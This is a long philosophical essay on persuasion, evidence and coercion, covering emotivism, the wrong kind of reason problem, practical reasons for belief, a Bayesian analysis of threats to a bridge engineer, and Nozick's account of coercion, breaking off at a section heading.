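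The emotivist would have a worse problem if the man could never say that he himself had been wrong about socialized medicine. In a 1968 paper, Stevenson argued that he could. People can sensibly admit that many things they approve of may not be right, because there may be considerations they have not yet taken into account that ought to influence them. The admission shows that they are prepared to change their minds. So the man could look back and admit that he had been wrong. But this explanation again uses the word "ought", which needed explaining.

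An emotivist can at least apply his theory of moral language to the word "relevant". Allan reads Stevenson as holding that a speaker who calls something a good reason ascribes certain qualities to it and also expresses a favourable attitude, which she invites others to share. Similarly, someone who calls the expulsion irrelevant expresses disapproval of letting it affect one's opinion. Stevenson gives an example of a person who takes this kind of attitude to his own motives: a conscript discovers that he is afraid of being killed and, out of shame, decides to inhibit the fear. The man in the club could likewise be ashamed of his fear and try to think about socialized medicine without it.

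This is an improvement, because it describes what people do when they rule a consideration out, and it appeals only to attitudes. But the club can make threats about these attitudes too. Suppose it also expels any member who says that membership has no bearing on politics, and the man stops being ashamed. He has now changed his mind about relevance for the same sort of reason that he changed his mind about medicine. An emotivist can call this new threat irrelevant, and the next one, without contradicting himself. But his only answer to each threat is another attitude, which the club could use a further threat to change. Philosophers who believe in objective truths about relevance would say that threats don't change those truths, but they then have to explain how anyone finds out what the truths are.

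### Telling, guiding and pressing

Several critics approached the difficulty by asking what a speaker does with moral language. R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that telling someone to do something is different from getting him to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of criticism with a speaker who knows that her hearer likes to annoy her by doing the opposite of what she asks. She says "Keep the window closed" to make him open it. She is telling him to do one thing and trying to get him to do the opposite, so the meaning of her sentence can't be the effect she hopes it will have. Emotivists seem to confuse meaning with intended effect when they explain moral language by its influence on attitudes.

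Stevenson has a reasonable defence on the meaning of moral words. Emotive meaning, as he defined it, is a settled tendency of a word and does not depend on what a speaker wants on a particular occasion. He also came to describe that tendency more carefully, in a way that leaves listeners free to decline the attitude. Allan notes that Stevenson first wrote of moral terms "evoking" attitudes, and later accepted J. O. Urmson's suggestion that "inviting" was better.

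The defence supports his account of reasons less well, because he still defined a reason by the effect a speaker expects. But Hare's distinction does not by itself separate evidence from threats. An inspector may show an engineer his load tests to get her to sign, and there is nothing wrong with that if the tests are sound.

W. D. Falk's article "Goading and Guiding" (1953) comes closer to identifying what is wrong with the secretary's remark. Goading someone means driving him towards an action with whatever will move him, while guiding him means helping him see for himself what can be said for it. Stevenson had anticipated a similar complaint in his 1937 article. As *That Simple, Indefinable, Nonnatural Property Good* (1982) recounts, he imagined readers protesting that when they ask whether something is good, they want a truth to guide them, not "mere influence, mere advice". He replied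 that he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about.

Emotivists can give a better answer than that short one. In *Ethics and Language* Stevenson said that moral judgments lead people to change their attitudes rather than commanding them to. He warned that his own model, with its imperative "do so as well", made speakers seem to want only to convert others, when most want to understand one another.

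Allan describes what people want when they ask for moral advice. A newly married woman who believes she should obey God asks her pastor whether God forbids the contraceptive pill. She already knows what matters to her and is looking for a fact. A young father must choose between putting his aged mother in a nursing home and caring for her himself, which would disrupt his own family. He does not know what should decide the matter. A friend can guide him by mentioning new facts or dwelling on familiar ones until he sees the situation differently and his attitudes settle.

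This is recognizably what good advisers do. But a bad adviser could also settle the father's attitudes by hinting that the neighbours will shun any man who sends his mother away. To call this goading, an emotivist needs a way to separate the two kinds of advice. Allan's distinction between levels of attitude might provide one. Most people have lasting, reflective ideals about what kind of person to be, as well as passing wants, and he thinks morality concerns the ideals. The emotivist could then say that the bad adviser goads the father because he plays on a fear that the father, on reflection, does not want to act on. The secretary would be goading the man in the club for the same reason.

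I think this would be right about many people's fears, but it depends too much on who is being threatened.

Some people admire a club or a political party more than anything else, and loyalty to it is one of their ideals. A threat to expel them would work on an attitude they fully endorse, but it would still give them no information about health care.

G. J. Warnock's complaint was broader. In the sentence that ends with "efficacious manipulation", he also took emotivists to be saying that moral discourse is "a matter not of argument but of psychological pressure". This is an unfair summary of Stevenson, who thought that people underestimate moral reasoning and, in the preface to *Facts and Values*, blamed ignorance for much of the conviction that it is "never really worthwhile". But Warnock could concede this and keep his complaint. If some of what Stevenson calls reasons are threats, people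 could exchange many reasons and still be pressuring one another.

Alasdair MacIntyre took the charge furthest in *After Virtue* (1981), where he argued that emotivism erases the difference between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. If a moral judgment only expresses the speaker's attitude and influences the hearer's, the speaker has no impersonal standard to appeal to. Arguing with someone and manipulating her are then two ways of making her attitudes match one's own.

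Mahon explains in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists* that MacIntyre rejected emotivism as a theory of what moral sentences mean, but thought it largely correct about how some people had come to use them. MacIntyre drew on the economist John Maynard Keynes's recollection of how G. E. Moore's admirers argued about what was good. They believed they were detecting a special property, but the people who sounded most certain won. Moore gasped in disbelief, Lytton Strachey kept a grim silence and Lowes Dickinson shrugged. Stevenson had been Moore's pupil, and MacIntyre thought he had mistaken this circle's habits for moral language in general. Elsewhere, MacIntyre complained that Stevenson's examples show "a thoroughly unpleasant world" in which people are always trying to get at one another.

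Satris calls MacIntyre's interpretations of Stevenson travesties, and on this last point he has some evidence. In 1937 Stevenson wrote that moral disagreement need involve "no domineering, since each may be willing to give ear to the other's influence". That suggests the best emotivist answer to MacIntyre. Some speakers are willing to change their own minds and others are not, and some hide what they are doing while others do it openly. These differences exist whatever moral words mean. The secretary, for instance, is not open to influence, since nothing the man could say about health care would make the club keep him. An emotivist can describe this difference as accurately as MacIntyre can, and can condemn the secretary as strongly.

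MacIntyre would probably reply that, on the emotivist's own theory, this condemnation is one more attempt to influence people. That is true, but it doesn't show that the difference has disappeared. The emotivist has given up the idea that a standard independent of everyone's attitudes supports the condemnation. According to Mahon, MacIntyre thinks that ordinary speakers appeal to such a standard when they say "That is bad!", and that anyone who accepts emotivism should therefore stop talking this way. Stevenson admitted that his analysis gave no assurance that dictators would fail if nobody opposed them, but he didn't think that believing in objective moral truths would make people any safer.

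### Later expressivist accounts

Expressivists, the emotivists' successors, also explain moral statements by the attitudes speakers express with them, but they have tried to say more about what it is to call something a reason. Sinclair (2016), in *Reasons, inescapability and persuasion*, starts from statements of the form "F is a reason for A to do this", where F is a fact and the reason is normative, the kind Stevenson had not addressed.

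Sinclair imagines a glass of water and two people, Anna and Brian. Anna wants a drink, and Brian will die of dehydration without one. The fact that the glass contains water is a reason for Anna to drink it and also a reason for her to give it to Brian. The first reason depends on her thirst, but we would still think she had the second if helping Brian served none of her desires. Sinclair calls reasons of this second kind inescapable, and he assumes that all moral reasons are like this. Lacking a desire that the action would serve need not remove such a reason, and having one is not enough to create it.

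This assumption leads to a puzzle. Many philosophers accept a view they trace to David Hume, that a person has a reason to do something only if it would promote some desire of hers. If that is true and moral reasons are inescapable, there are no moral reasons. Richard Joyce accepts this conclusion. He thinks statements about moral reasons are untrue but can still be useful, because they may help give people new desires. Mark Schroeder thinks moral reasons exist but are not fully inescapable. Sinclair rejects the Humean view and suggests that the practical purpose of statements about moral reasons, which Joyce treats as a useful side effect, should be part of the explanation of what they mean.

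Inescapability clearly distinguishes the two considerations facing the man in the club. The prospect of expulsion gives him a reason to speak against socialized medicine only because he wants to remain a member, so he loses that reason if he gets bored with the club. But if the fact that some patients cannot afford a doctor is a moral reason to support the policy, it remains one even if he doesn't care about them. An expressivist can therefore say that the prospect of expulsion is not a moral reason, however strongly it moves him. She can also explain why people insist on this. When they call the patients' need a moral reason, they express an attitude in favour of its counting with him whatever he wants. This answer is better than Stevenson's because it identifies a difference between the two considerations that people could be responding to.

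But the test fails if we change the threat slightly. Suppose the secretary says that if the man speaks in favour of socialized medicine, the club will expel his elderly brother, who has no other company. The brother's loneliness is a moral reason for the man to keep quiet, even if he no longer cares about his brother, so it is inescapable in Sinclair's sense. Yet it is as irrelevant to the merits of socialized medicine as the man's own membership was. The contractor's visit to the engineer raises the same problem. She may have a moral reason to spare him, whether or not she pities him, but his ruin has no bearing on how strong the welds are.

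Sinclair says that inescapability is necessary for a moral reason but not sufficient, and that rules of etiquette seem to have it too. He is also concerned with reasons for action, whereas Brandt's man changed an attitude. In Brandt's original case, the club punishes only what members say, so the man could approve of socialized medicine in private and keep his membership. This suggests that the threat bears on whether to speak, not on whether the policy deserves his approval. Philosophers often say that such a threat is the wrong kind of reason for the attitude. An expressivist could try to capture this by saying that we disapprove of letting the threat affect his opinion of the policy, though we may not mind if it affects what he says at dinner. She would still need to explain what makes a consideration bear on the policy itself rather than on the consequences of holding or voicing an opinion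 about it.

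## Evidence for a claim and incentives to accept it

If the club's threat has no bearing on the merits of socialized medicine, a natural proposal is that the legitimacy of persuasion depends on its content. Under this content test, someone who wants another person to accept a claim may offer evidence for it, but not a mere incentive to believe it. A mere incentive is a benefit of holding the belief, or a harm from not holding it, that has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

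The idea seems clear enough for a factual question, such as the state of a weld. But Brandt's man came to disapprove of something, and disapproval isn't obviously true or false. A general version of the test has to explain what makes a consideration bear on approval, admiration or desire in the right way, and philosophers have found this surprisingly hard.

### The demon who demands admiration

The difficulty arose in attempts to define value. On the fitting-attitude analysis, a valuable thing is one that it is fitting to favour. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) traces this analysis back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889. Many recent versions refer to reasons instead, so that an admirable person is one whom there is reason to admire. Roger Crisp objected with a story about a demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud.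 The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is still worthless.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson give a more ordinary example, in which a rich friend is generous but touchy and will stop giving presents to anyone he suspects of envying him. The risk of losing his presents is a good reason not to envy his possessions, but it doesn't make them any less enviable. Philosophers call reasons like this the wrong kind of reason. The task of explaining what is wrong with them is called the wrong kind of reason problem.

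We can't separate the right reasons to admire something from the wrong ones by saying that the right ones are facts about the thing and the wrong ones are facts about the admiration. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen showed this by changing Crisp's story so that the demon will punish people who do not admire *him*. His readiness to punish them is a fact about him, and it gives them a strong reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. A careless version of the content test would go wrong in the same way by allowing "This is the bridge that will cost you your job" because it is a statement about the bridge.

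Excluding threats by name doesn't help because, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out, the demon could promise a reward instead. Sinclair has to deal with such a case, in which a demon offers Barbara ten dollars if noticing that an object is green moves her, even slightly, to pick it up. A friend who wants her to have the money will approve of her being moved in this way. On the simplest version of Sinclair's expressivism, people express this same attitude of approval when they call something a moral reason. But nobody would say that an object's being green is a moral reason to pick it up.

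Sinclair therefore adds that the approval must itself rest on the right kind of reason. He adapts Mark Schroeder's suggestion that every attitude has a distinctive purpose, and that the right reasons for an attitude come from benefits connected with that purpose. Being disposed to respond to certain features of a situation normally helps people act well in it, but Barbara would collect her ten dollars whether or not her new disposition helped her act well. The expressivist can therefore explain why the demon's money is the wrong kind of reason, but to do so she needs an account of what each attitude is for as well as an account of moral language.

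Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen propose that a right reason plays two roles. It justifies the attitude, and it is what the person favours the thing for. People admire a brave woman for her courage, and her courage justifies their admiration. By contrast, even if wanting some mud for its own sake would keep a demon away, nobody who wants it for its own sake wants it for that reason. But Folke Tersman gave the counterexample of a demon who demands that people admire him for his determination to punish those who don't. If anyone manages to do so, the demon's determination plays both roles, yet he is still despicable. D'Arms suggested adding that the reason must bear on what the attitude is characteristically concerned with, as admiration is concerned with strengths. However, "strength" may already imply value, which the analysis is meant to define.

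The idea that a reason both supports a conclusion and serves as a premise for reaching it works better for belief. If a cat comes in soaking wet, its owner can infer from the wet fur that it is raining, so the fur plays both roles. Believing that a serious problem in one's life has a solution may be comforting, but nobody can infer from the comfort that the solution exists. Likewise, someone who will be dismissed unless he signs off on some welds cannot infer from the threat that the welds are sound.

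### Reasons that bear on a question

Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, argues that the common definition of a normative reason, as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, is what makes it hard to separate evidence for a belief from incentives to hold it. Suppose a butler suspected of murder wanted revenge on the victim. His motive counts in favour of believing him guilty. Suppose also that a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you are such a terrible liar that you can only do so if you believe what you say. The threat then also counts in favour of believing him guilty.

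Many people will answer that the threat isn't a reason to believe anything. Hieronymi agrees that it is the wrong kind of reason, but she points out that defining a reason as something that counts in favour doesn't explain why. A philosopher can have good reason to suppose something for the sake of argument because it will move the discussion along. If counting in favour is all that matters, the fact that a belief would advance her career should be just as good a reason to believe it. Replying that the career benefit doesn't *justify* the belief doesn't help, because we would still have to explain why this sort of justification is the wrong sort.

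Hieronymi instead defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he did it, while the mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did it. The first question is the right one for belief because once you have settled for yourself that the butler did it, you already believe it. But you can be completely convinced that it would be good to believe him guilty and still think him innocent. You would then have a belief about a belief, and perhaps a strong wish that you could change your mind. Hieronymi calls reasons that bear on the first question constitutive and those that bear on the second extrinsic.

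This improves on the demon literature because it explains the difference by what the person does with the reason rather than by what the reason mentions. It also extends to attitudes other than belief, if we can identify the questions a person settles in holding them. Hieronymi has suggested elsewhere that resentment involves answers to several questions, including whether the other person really did wrong. If resentment is ruining your sleep, that is a reason to get rid of it, but you cannot forgive someone for that reason. The man in the club would likewise have to work out what question he settles when he disapproves of a policy. That question presumably concerns patients and taxes rather than his membership.

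Hieronymi's account is less demanding than the content test in one respect. Hieronymi counts anything that a person *takes* to bear on the question as a constitutive reason, so an engineer who judged the strength of a weld by reading tea leaves would have a constitutive reason, though a terrible one. Hieronymi accepts this and leaves it to further argument to separate good constitutive reasons from bad ones. The content test has to require that the consideration really does bear on the question.

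Hieronymi thinks the distinction does not apply to ordinary actions. Any reason for cooking dinner, including the benefits of cooking it, bears on the single question of whether to cook. Signing a certificate is also an action, so the employer's threat is a straightforward reason for the engineer to sign, even though it is the wrong kind of reason to believe that the bridge is safe. Excluding the threat from her decision requires the further premise that a signature on this certificate is supposed to depend on whether the bridge is safe. No theory of reasons could supply that premise, because it is a fact about certificates.

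In *Fittingness First*, Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way reverse the usual order of explanation. They treat it as basic that some attitudes fit their objects and others do not, and they explain reasons in terms of fittingness. The demon's threat then poses no problem for the analysis of value, since the threat doesn't make it fitting to admire him. That may well be correct, but it won't help anyone find out whether a consideration is relevant.

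### Believing for a reward

Threats and bribes seem to be poor tools for producing belief. Blaise Pascal's wager is the famous example. Pascal argued that it pays to believe in God. On the usual reading, his reason is that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything one could lose by believing. An unbeliever who finds no fault with this argument still doesn't believe in God, and Pascal has him protest that he is made in such a way that he cannot.

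Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, considers whether our lack of control over our beliefs explains why most people think a belief's benefits are irrelevant to its rationality. He compares belief with height. He would be worse off if he were two feet shorter, but nobody would call his present height rational, plausibly because he has no control over it.

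However, Pascal advised his unbeliever to go to church and imitate believers until belief came. People have a good deal of indirect control over what they think. In an example that Kelly takes from Richard Feldman, someone offers you a large sum if you come to believe that the lights are on in your office, so you go and turn them on. An anxious parent who can't sleep without believing that a child has arrived safely can often acquire that belief with a phone call. Nobody deceives himself in either case. If the engineer's employer wanted her to *believe* in the bridge, she could similarly have the bad welds replaced.

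These people change the world or collect evidence, and the evidence then produces the belief. The money explains why Feldman's man crossed the room, but he believes the lights are on because he can see them. This suggests that belief resists incentives for reasons beyond a lack of willpower. Hieronymi (2009) says in *Believing at Will* that many philosophers regard the inability to believe at will as a deep fact about belief rather than a limit of human psychology. Her earlier account explains why they might be right. If believing that the bridge is safe just is having settled whether it is safe, a person who has settled only whether they would be paid for believing it has not yet formed the belief.

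Nishi Shah reaches a similar conclusion from how people deliberate about what to believe. An engineer who asks herself whether to believe that a bridge is safe finds that she is asking whether it is safe. Only evidence helps her answer that question, so Shah infers that only evidence can be a reason for belief.

This is convincing about open deliberation but less so about the rest of mental life, where people often come to believe what suits them without deliberating. The director's promotion could influence the engineer in this way, making her slightly more ready to forget a bad measurement. But it would work only as long as she didn't notice, because if she caught herself reasoning from her salary to the strength of the steel, she would have to stop or find a better-looking argument.

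### Whether practical reasons for belief are real reasons

Some philosophers think all this shows only that practical reasons for belief are hard to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* describes the opposing view, that the demon gives people at most a reason to try to desire something bad, not a reason to desire it. On this view, Pascal's argument gives people a reason to get themselves to believe in God, which they confuse with a reason to believe.

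Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard both held something like this. In Gibbard's example, Cleopatra has ordered an unjust execution, and her courtier has good reason to be angry, although showing anger would be dangerous. Gibbard says it is rational for him both to be angry and to want not to be. D'Arms and Jacobson replied that a courtier who felt everything Gibbard endorses would be angry at the queen while vainly wishing he weren't. This is odd advice for a man in his position. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add that the demon rewards people for desiring the mud, not for wanting or trying to desire it. If an action's good effects are reasons to perform it, they see no ground for denying that an attitude's good effects are reasons to have it.

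Susanna Rinard defends a general principle, Equal Treatment, that would support them. She argues that we should use precisely the same method to decide whether it is rational to have a belief as we use for other states, but she doesn't try to establish which method is right. If it is rational to be in whatever state has the highest expected value, for example, then it is rational to believe that the bridge is safe when that belief has the highest expected value, whatever the welds are like. Stephanie Leary likewise argues that anyone who accepts practical reasons for action but not for belief needs to explain the difference. She also holds that people can sometimes believe for practical reasons.

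Kelly disagrees. He accepts that it can be rational to *cause* oneself to hold an irrational belief, as it might be if the mob were at the door. But he thinks we should judge the act of causing a belief separately from the belief itself, and that practical considerations never make a belief rational in the way they make an action rational. An athlete with overwhelming evidence that she will lose is rational to expect to lose, even if expecting it slows her down.

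An opponent can fairly say that this example appeals to a standard she doesn't share. She can ask why only evidence should make a belief rational, when other things can make it good to have. Hieronymi's answer seems the best available. Anyone who believes something is open to certain challenges, such as "But what about the cracks?", and can't answer them by citing the belief's benefits. McHugh and Way question another assumption behind Equal Treatment, that reasons for action are the model for all reasons. Attitudes are rarely under voluntary control, and there can be reasons for an attitude that does nobody any good.

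The content test can be applied without settling this dispute. Suppose that Rinard is right and a threatened engineer has a real and weighty reason to believe that her bridge is safe. That reason is still not evidence, and it is of no use to a driver, who would be endangered by bad welds but has no stake in the engineer's salary. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen make a similar point about value. If a demon forbids people to favour something excellent, they have a reason not to favour it that may outweigh its merits without cancelling them. If practical reasons for belief are real, though, a person who believes under threat need not be irrational, so irrationality can't explain what is wrong with threats. The fault must lie in what the threatener did to her, or in what her belief is now worth to others.

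### What the engineer can infer from a threat

For factual claims, probability defines fairly exactly what counts as evidence. A piece of news is evidence about whether a bridge is safe if the news is more likely when the bridge is safe than when it is unsafe, or less likely. If it is equally likely in both cases, it is not evidence.

Suppose that the engineer starts out 70 percent confident that the bridge is safe. It helps to imagine a thousand bridges like this one, of which 700 are safe and 300 are not. An inspector reports cracks in 10 percent of safe bridges, where they are harmless or where he has made a mistake, and in 80 percent of unsafe ones. That gives 70 reports about safe bridges and 240 about unsafe ones. If she receives such a report, the probability that her bridge is safe falls to 70 out of 310, or about 0.23. In symbols, this is Bayes' theorem:

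P(safe | report) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

Suppose that her employer threatens to dismiss her, and that he threatens a fifth of his engineers whether or not their bridges are safe. He will make 140 threats over safe bridges and 60 over unsafe ones, so the probability that her bridge is safe is still 140 out of 200, or 0.7. The content test was made for this case, in which the threat may change what she does but should not change her opinion of the bridge.

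But most employers are not so indiscriminate. If the bridge is sound, the employer can show her the inspector's figures and has little need to threaten her. Suppose he makes threats over 10 percent of safe bridges and 40 percent of unsafe ones. Then 70 of the 190 threats concern safe bridges, and a threat should lower her estimate that the bridge is safe to about 0.37. Pressure to accept a claim can therefore be evidence against it. If he doesn't threaten her, her estimate should rise to about 0.78, since he makes no threat over 630 safe bridges and 180 unsafe ones.

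She may still sign. Suppose certifying a safe bridge is worth 1 to her, certifying an unsafe one is worth −10, and refusing is worth 0. When she puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so she refuses. The threat lowers her estimate to 0.37, which makes signing worth about −5.9. But if refusing now means losing her job, and that is worth −8 to her, signing is the better choice. She would have refused when she thought the bridge was probably safe, but she signs once she thinks it probably isn't, so her signature would mislead anyone who took it as a record of her opinion.

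A threat can also be evidence that a bridge is safe. An employer who is rude only when he is certain might make threats over 40 percent of safe bridges and 10 percent of unsafe ones, and his threat should then raise her estimate of the probability that the bridge is safe to about 0.9. Hieronymi gives an example of an incentive that supports the belief it rewards. You are hiring someone to run a propaganda campaign, and you notice that one candidate has somehow made you feel it would be good to believe that she is the best person for the job. Her success in making you feel this is quite a good reason to think she is the best person for it.

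These cases complicate the content test, because a threat can be both evidence and an incentive. The employer's threat is about the engineer's job, but the fact that he made it may be evidence about the bridge. It would be strange if the threat became legitimate persuasion just because she could learn something from it. To avoid that result, a defender of the test has to consider how the employer intends the threat to work. He isn't inviting her to infer anything about the welds, and he might well have kept quiet if he thought she would. This amendment is sensible, but it concerns the speaker's purpose rather than the content of what he offers.

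### Incentives to investigate

An incentive can also affect what someone believes by affecting what she investigates. Kelly imagines a person who always believes exactly what her evidence supports, but who looks for more evidence only when she dislikes the conclusion, hoping that it will change. Kelly observes that her beliefs will drift towards the ones that benefit her, even though the evidence she has at the time supports each of them.

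A frightened engineer might try to convince herself that a bridge is safe by ordering another load test whenever the results are bad and stopping as soon as her confidence reaches 90 percent. If she takes every result into account, her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by their probability. So if she starts at 70 percent, her chance of ever reaching 90 percent is at most 0.7/0.9, or about 78 percent. One in ten of the bridges she passes at exactly 90 percent will still be unsafe. If she forgets the bad tests or explains them away, her chance of reaching 90 percent can be higher than 78 percent.

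The engineer's final reasons pass the content test if one applies it only to them, because they are all measurements. But she has these measurements and not others because of the threat. A ban on every incentive, however, would also exclude the lawyer's remark about prosecution, which isn't evidence about the bridge either. The difference is that a penalty for false certificates gives the engineer a motive to find out whether the bridge is safe, while a penalty for refusing to certify gives her a motive to find that it is. It seems reasonable to allow incentives like the lawyer's, as long as they depend on whether the answer is correct and not on which answer it is. They are acceptable because of their effect on inquiry, even though they aren't evidence about the welds.

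### True evidence, misleadingly chosen

Suppose next that the inspector wants the bridge open and gives the engineer genuine test results for five welds, all of which passed. Each result bears on whether the bridge is safe. Suppose also that welds pass independently, 95 percent of the time on a safe bridge and 60 percent on an unsafe one. The probability that five welds all pass is then about 0.77 if the bridge is safe and 0.08 if it isn't. If the engineer takes the five for a random sample, her confidence that the bridge is safe will rise from 0.7 to about 0.96.

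In fact he tested forty welds and picked out five that passed. He could have found five on almost any bridge, safe or not, so if she knew how he had chosen them, her confidence would stay at about 0.7. He has not lied to her or threatened anyone, and he has offered only evidence, yet he has moved her opinion further than an honest report might have.

A defender of the content test could say that the inspector falsely implied that the five results were typical. That is probably true here, since an engineer expects an inspector to tell her about failures. It would be less clear with a salesman or an advocate, whom people expect to argue one side. The hearer then needs to know what she is entitled to assume about how the speaker chose the evidence, and she can't learn that from the five results.

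### Questions about what to do

The test is clearest for questions of fact. Many arguments are about what to do, and then the consequences of a choice are part of what people have to consider. Once the engineer has certified the bridge, the town council has to decide whether to open it this month or wait until the approach road is finished. Ambulance times are relevant to that decision, and so are the contractor's losses, which had no place in the engineer's decision.

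Whether a threat is relevant depends on which question the council is answering. If a mayor says "Open it now or I will cut the library's budget", his threat doesn't affect whether an early opening would be good for traffic, but it does affect whether it would be good for the town overall, because the town would otherwise lose library hours. A consequence is relevant to a practical question, one about what to do, even when someone has attached it on purpose. Likewise, union members who threaten to strike give the company information relevant to whether raising pay is in its interest.

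A rule that forbade the council to consider how anyone will respond to the opening would exclude much that it ought to know, such as whether lorry drivers will use the new route. A narrower rule would exclude only consequences that someone has attached to the decision to get his way. Suppose a hauliers' association says it will blockade the town hall if the bridge stays shut, and a police officer who has heard of the plan tells the council the same thing. Both describe the same blockade, with the same harm to the town, so any test based only on what the council has learned about its choice must treat the two statements alike.

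## Threats, offers and warnings

Most people would resent the hauliers' message about the blockade and be grateful for the police officer's. If both messages give the council the same reason to open the bridge, people must object to how the hauliers gave that reason.

### Giving someone a reason

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch builds on his earlier article *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) to distinguish three ways of giving a person a normative reason to act. One is to point out a reason that already exists. For example, a man is about to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him, and a friend reminds him how a scene would affect the department. The friend doesn't create a new reason, because the effect on the department already counted against the plan.

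A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it. They already had a general reason to save money, and because of the higher price, that reason now favours buying less milk. Enoch calls this triggering a reason. He contrasts it with a request, such as asking a colleague to read a mediocre draft on a subject that doesn't interest him. The colleague had no reason to read it before, and now he has one because someone asked him.

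A threat triggers a reason, as the price of milk does. The engineer always had a reason to protect her income, and her employer's threat made signing the certificate a way to protect it. Her reason to sign is therefore genuine. Enoch takes a more extreme example from David Estlund, in which a brutal dictator's young son "orders" you to do something. The boy has no authority over you, but if you disobey, his father will fly into a rage and hurt innocent people. You now have a strong reason to do as the boy says, and probably an obligation, but only because doing so would protect those people.

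Enoch observes that "If you don't do this, I will kill you" gives a hearer the same reason as "If you don't do this, Bad Guy will kill you", other things being equal. The speaker's intention helps to make the first sentence a threat but adds nothing to the hearer's reason. A request, however, hasn't worked as intended if a colleague reads a draft only because the head of department overheard it and he wants to keep her happy. A threat still works on someone who treats it like news of an approaching storm. An employer who threatens an engineer doesn't need the engineer to respect the employer's wishes or accept his right to ask.

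A threat can give someone a real reason and still be illegitimate, because it can be wrong to trigger that reason by changing the person's circumstances. Triggering a reason is not always wrong, since grocers do it whenever they change a price. A theory of coercion is meant to identify which ways of changing another person's circumstances are objectionable.

### Nozick's conditions

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick took a definition from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it with a series of counterexamples. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, goes through them in order. Applied to the bridge, the result is that the employer coerces the engineer into not refusing to sign if and only if all these conditions hold:

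1. He threatens to bring about some consequence, or to have someone else bring it about, if she refuses, and he knows that he is threatening her.
2. This consequence makes refusing substantially less attractive to her than it was. A threat to tie her shoelaces together would hardly do so.
3. Part of his reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes refusing worse for her. He needn't want her to comply. A robber who has bet a friend that his victim will resist, and who will shoot her if she does, has still coerced her if she hands over the money and he loses the bet.
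4. She does not refuse.
5. Part of her reason for not refusing is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely. If she is unafraid and signs only because a refusal would upset him, he hasn't coerced her.
6. She knows that he has threatened her. A walker who hears "One more step, and you are dead!" may stop because he sees a loose rock overhead and takes the shout for a friendly warning. The gunman who shouted hasn't coerced him.
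7. The consequence would leave her worse off, and would not merely make refusing pointless. Someone who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word gives you a good reason to stop talking, but you lose little by carrying on.

The fourth condition makes coercion successful by definition, so an engineer who defies her employer has suffered at most attempted coercion. Kiener reports that most theorists accept this, although Grant Lamond and others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. Success matters when deciding whether to blame the engineer for signing, but much less when judging whether the employer's way of persuading her was acceptable, since her courage in resisting would not make the method any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the difference between success and failure may depend on the victim's mood that day.

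A bluff can satisfy all seven conditions. If the employer has no power to dismiss the engineer but she believes he has, he has coerced her without triggering a reason for her to comply. She only thinks she has one, because her job was never at risk. American criminal law treats bluffs similarly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Special Considerations in Proving a Threat*, most courts have held that prosecutors need not prove that the speaker meant to carry out the threat.

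### The baseline problem

Nozick's conditions use the word "threat", which needs explaining. The Encyclopedia points out that a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both say "Your money or your life". In both cases you will die unless you pay, but the robber is threatening you, while the company may be offering to save you.

The usual way to distinguish threats from offers is to compare the proposal with a baseline, meaning the hearer's situation without it. The proposal is a threat if the outcome she would like less leaves her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. A robber makes a threat because he will shoot her if she keeps her money, whereas normally she could keep both her money and her life. A salesman selling a holiday package makes an offer because she gets no holiday if she doesn't buy it, and people don't normally get free holidays.

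Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean predicted, as when we expect the sun to rise, or morally required, as when we expect people to keep their promises even if they usually break them. The two can differ. In Nozick's best-known example, an owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he says he will not beat him the next day if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, because the slave can escape a beating, but it is a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him.

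Suppose an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. Nozick thought this was a threat. He proposed that when what normally happens differs from what morally ought to happen, we should use whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline, and the slave obviously prefers a life without beatings. In another of his cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also perform some unpleasant task. Perhaps the dealer ought not to supply drugs at all, but the addict would rather go on buying them at the usual price, so the new demand is a threat by Nozick's standard.

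The rule gives plausible answers to these two cases, but it is hard to see why the recipient's preference should determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. If it did so in every case, an employee who wanted his wages for no work could say he was being threatened whenever his manager asked him to turn up. Nozick's appeal to what usually happens is also too broad. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, but has only made them a worse offer.

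Rescues are harder to classify. Suppose a man in a boat finds a swimmer drowning and says he will pull her out for ten thousand dollars. She would drown without him, so he seems to be making her a very good offer. But if he has a duty to rescue her for free, he is threatening to leave her to die. It might also matter whether boatmen on that coast usually charge for rescues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if refusing an easy rescue does not violate the swimmer's rights, a theory based on rights implies that he can demand an exorbitant price without threatening or coercing her. Someone who accepts this can still call him an exploiter. That seems right as far as it goes, but it treats her payment as voluntary, even though she would have drowned if she had refused.

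### Wertheimer, Frankfurt and Raz

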